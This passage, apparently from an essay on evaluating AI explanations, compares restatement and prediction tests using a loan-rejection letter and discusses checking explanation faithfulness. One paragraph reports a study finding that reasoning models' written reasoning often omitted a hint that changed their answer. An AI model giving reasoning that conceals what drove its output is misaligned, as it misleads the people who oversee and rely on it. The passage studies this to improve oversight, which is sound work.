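How people receive an explanation can also affect how well they predict the model. Mindlin and colleagues gave one group a written report with all their explanations of an income model, while another group got the same information by choosing questions from a list. Among the 107 people they analysed, those who chose questions predicted the model better afterwards (p = 0.004), but the groups didn't differ significantly in how well they felt they understood it. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether, or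 how much, the written report helped. The people who improved most had often asked what would happen if one feature changed, although participants rated that kind of explanation as the least useful.

A low score on a prediction test can therefore mean either that the reader didn't understand the explanation or that she understood it but it contained too little to predict from. Her restatement can help distinguish the two. If the restatement includes every reason and both links, she has understood the letter, so rewriting the letter more clearly won't improve her predictions.

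### When the explanation is wrong about the model

No restatement test can detect an unfaithful explanation, however strict the scorer is. Suppose the lender's model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, and the letter leaves this out. The applicant could restate the letter perfectly, with all eight idea units and both links, and still be wrong about why the model rated her a high risk.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* compared participants' descriptions with the AI's rule rather than with the heatmap. When the heatmap had shifted, it partly highlighted a stretch of curve that hadn't affected the AI's decision. If a participant described that stretch accurately, the researchers would mark her description as incorrect, even though she would have passed a restatement test.

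Language models also produce explanations that leave out what drove the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In most of these cases, therefore, a person who read the reasoning carefully and restated every step would not have known what had changed the answer. Newer models may do better or worse.

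A counterfactual question could have exposed this. Someone who believes the written reasoning will wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the professor's remark.

Prediction tests catch an unfaithful explanation only if they include cases where the explanation predicts the wrong output. If applicants from certain postcodes also tend to have missed payments and high debts, someone who believes the lender's letter will predict most of the model's outputs correctly. The test will reveal her mistake only if it compares two applicants who are alike except for their postcode, and the tester has no particular reason to try such a pair if he also believes the letter.

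Developers can check faithfulness without any participants, and it makes sense to do so before asking people to restate anything. A common method is to change or remove the inputs described as important in the explanation and see whether the output changes accordingly. For the loan, the developer could clear the missed payments and see whether this lowers the risk more than any other single change. To check the condition, she could clear them for an otherwise identical applicant with little debt, where the drop should be smaller. She should also change the postcode, which shouldn't matter if the letter is complete. However, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* notes that the results of such checks depend on how the researcher alters the inputs, and that different measures of faithfulness can disagree about the same explanation.

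When people make wrong predictions, the tester also needs to know whether they misunderstood the letter or the letter misled them. Suppose she has 20 altered applications. Before testing anyone, she asks a colleague to work out from the letter alone what the model should do with each, then runs the model. If the colleague's answers match the model's on 14 of the 20, a reader who follows the letter perfectly will score 70%, so that score doesn't indicate misunderstanding. In the other six cases, the letter misleads people about the model. These cases don't prove that the letter is unfaithful, because it may describe the original decision correctly without applying to those applicants.

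### Which test for which purpose

A lender that wants to know whether a letter is clear should ask people to restate it, then compare their restatements with the text. The results of a prediction test would also depend on how well readers apply what they have read and whether the letter is right about the model. Restatements will also show which sentence people misread, which a wrong prediction usually doesn't. Engineers should separately check that the letter is faithful to the model, because making a false letter clearer only helps people believe it.

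An applicant needs to know what counted against her and what she could change; she doesn't need to predict how the model will treat other people. A short conversation modeled on teach-back suits this better than a scored test. Once she can explain the decision correctly, the lender can ask what she thinks would happen if she made a change she is considering, such as using her savings to pay off part of the debt. The lender should run that change through the model before telling her whether she is right, because her debt and savings would both fall and the letter doesn't show what the result would be.

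Someone who will oversee the model needs a prediction test with many more cases than an applicant would see. The test should include rare kinds of applicant and cases the model is known to get wrong. For each case, the officer should say what the model will output and, separately, whether she would accept it, because these are different skills. Explanations helped Papantonis and Belle's participants predict the model's output, but didn't help them judge whether it was correct.

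She should also explain some of her predictions. An officer who predicts 18 of 20 outputs correctly for the wrong reasons is like the nine people who predicted the AI well but misdescribed its rule. Her method works on the cases she has practised on, but it may stop working when a different kind of applicant appears. Instruction can correct her reasons if they are wrong, but the sugar factory experiments suggest that instruction alone might not change how she works. Saying the reasons aloud while she goes through real files may help, since instruction improved people's control of the factory only when they talked through what they were doing. Nobody seems to have tested this with people who oversee AI models.
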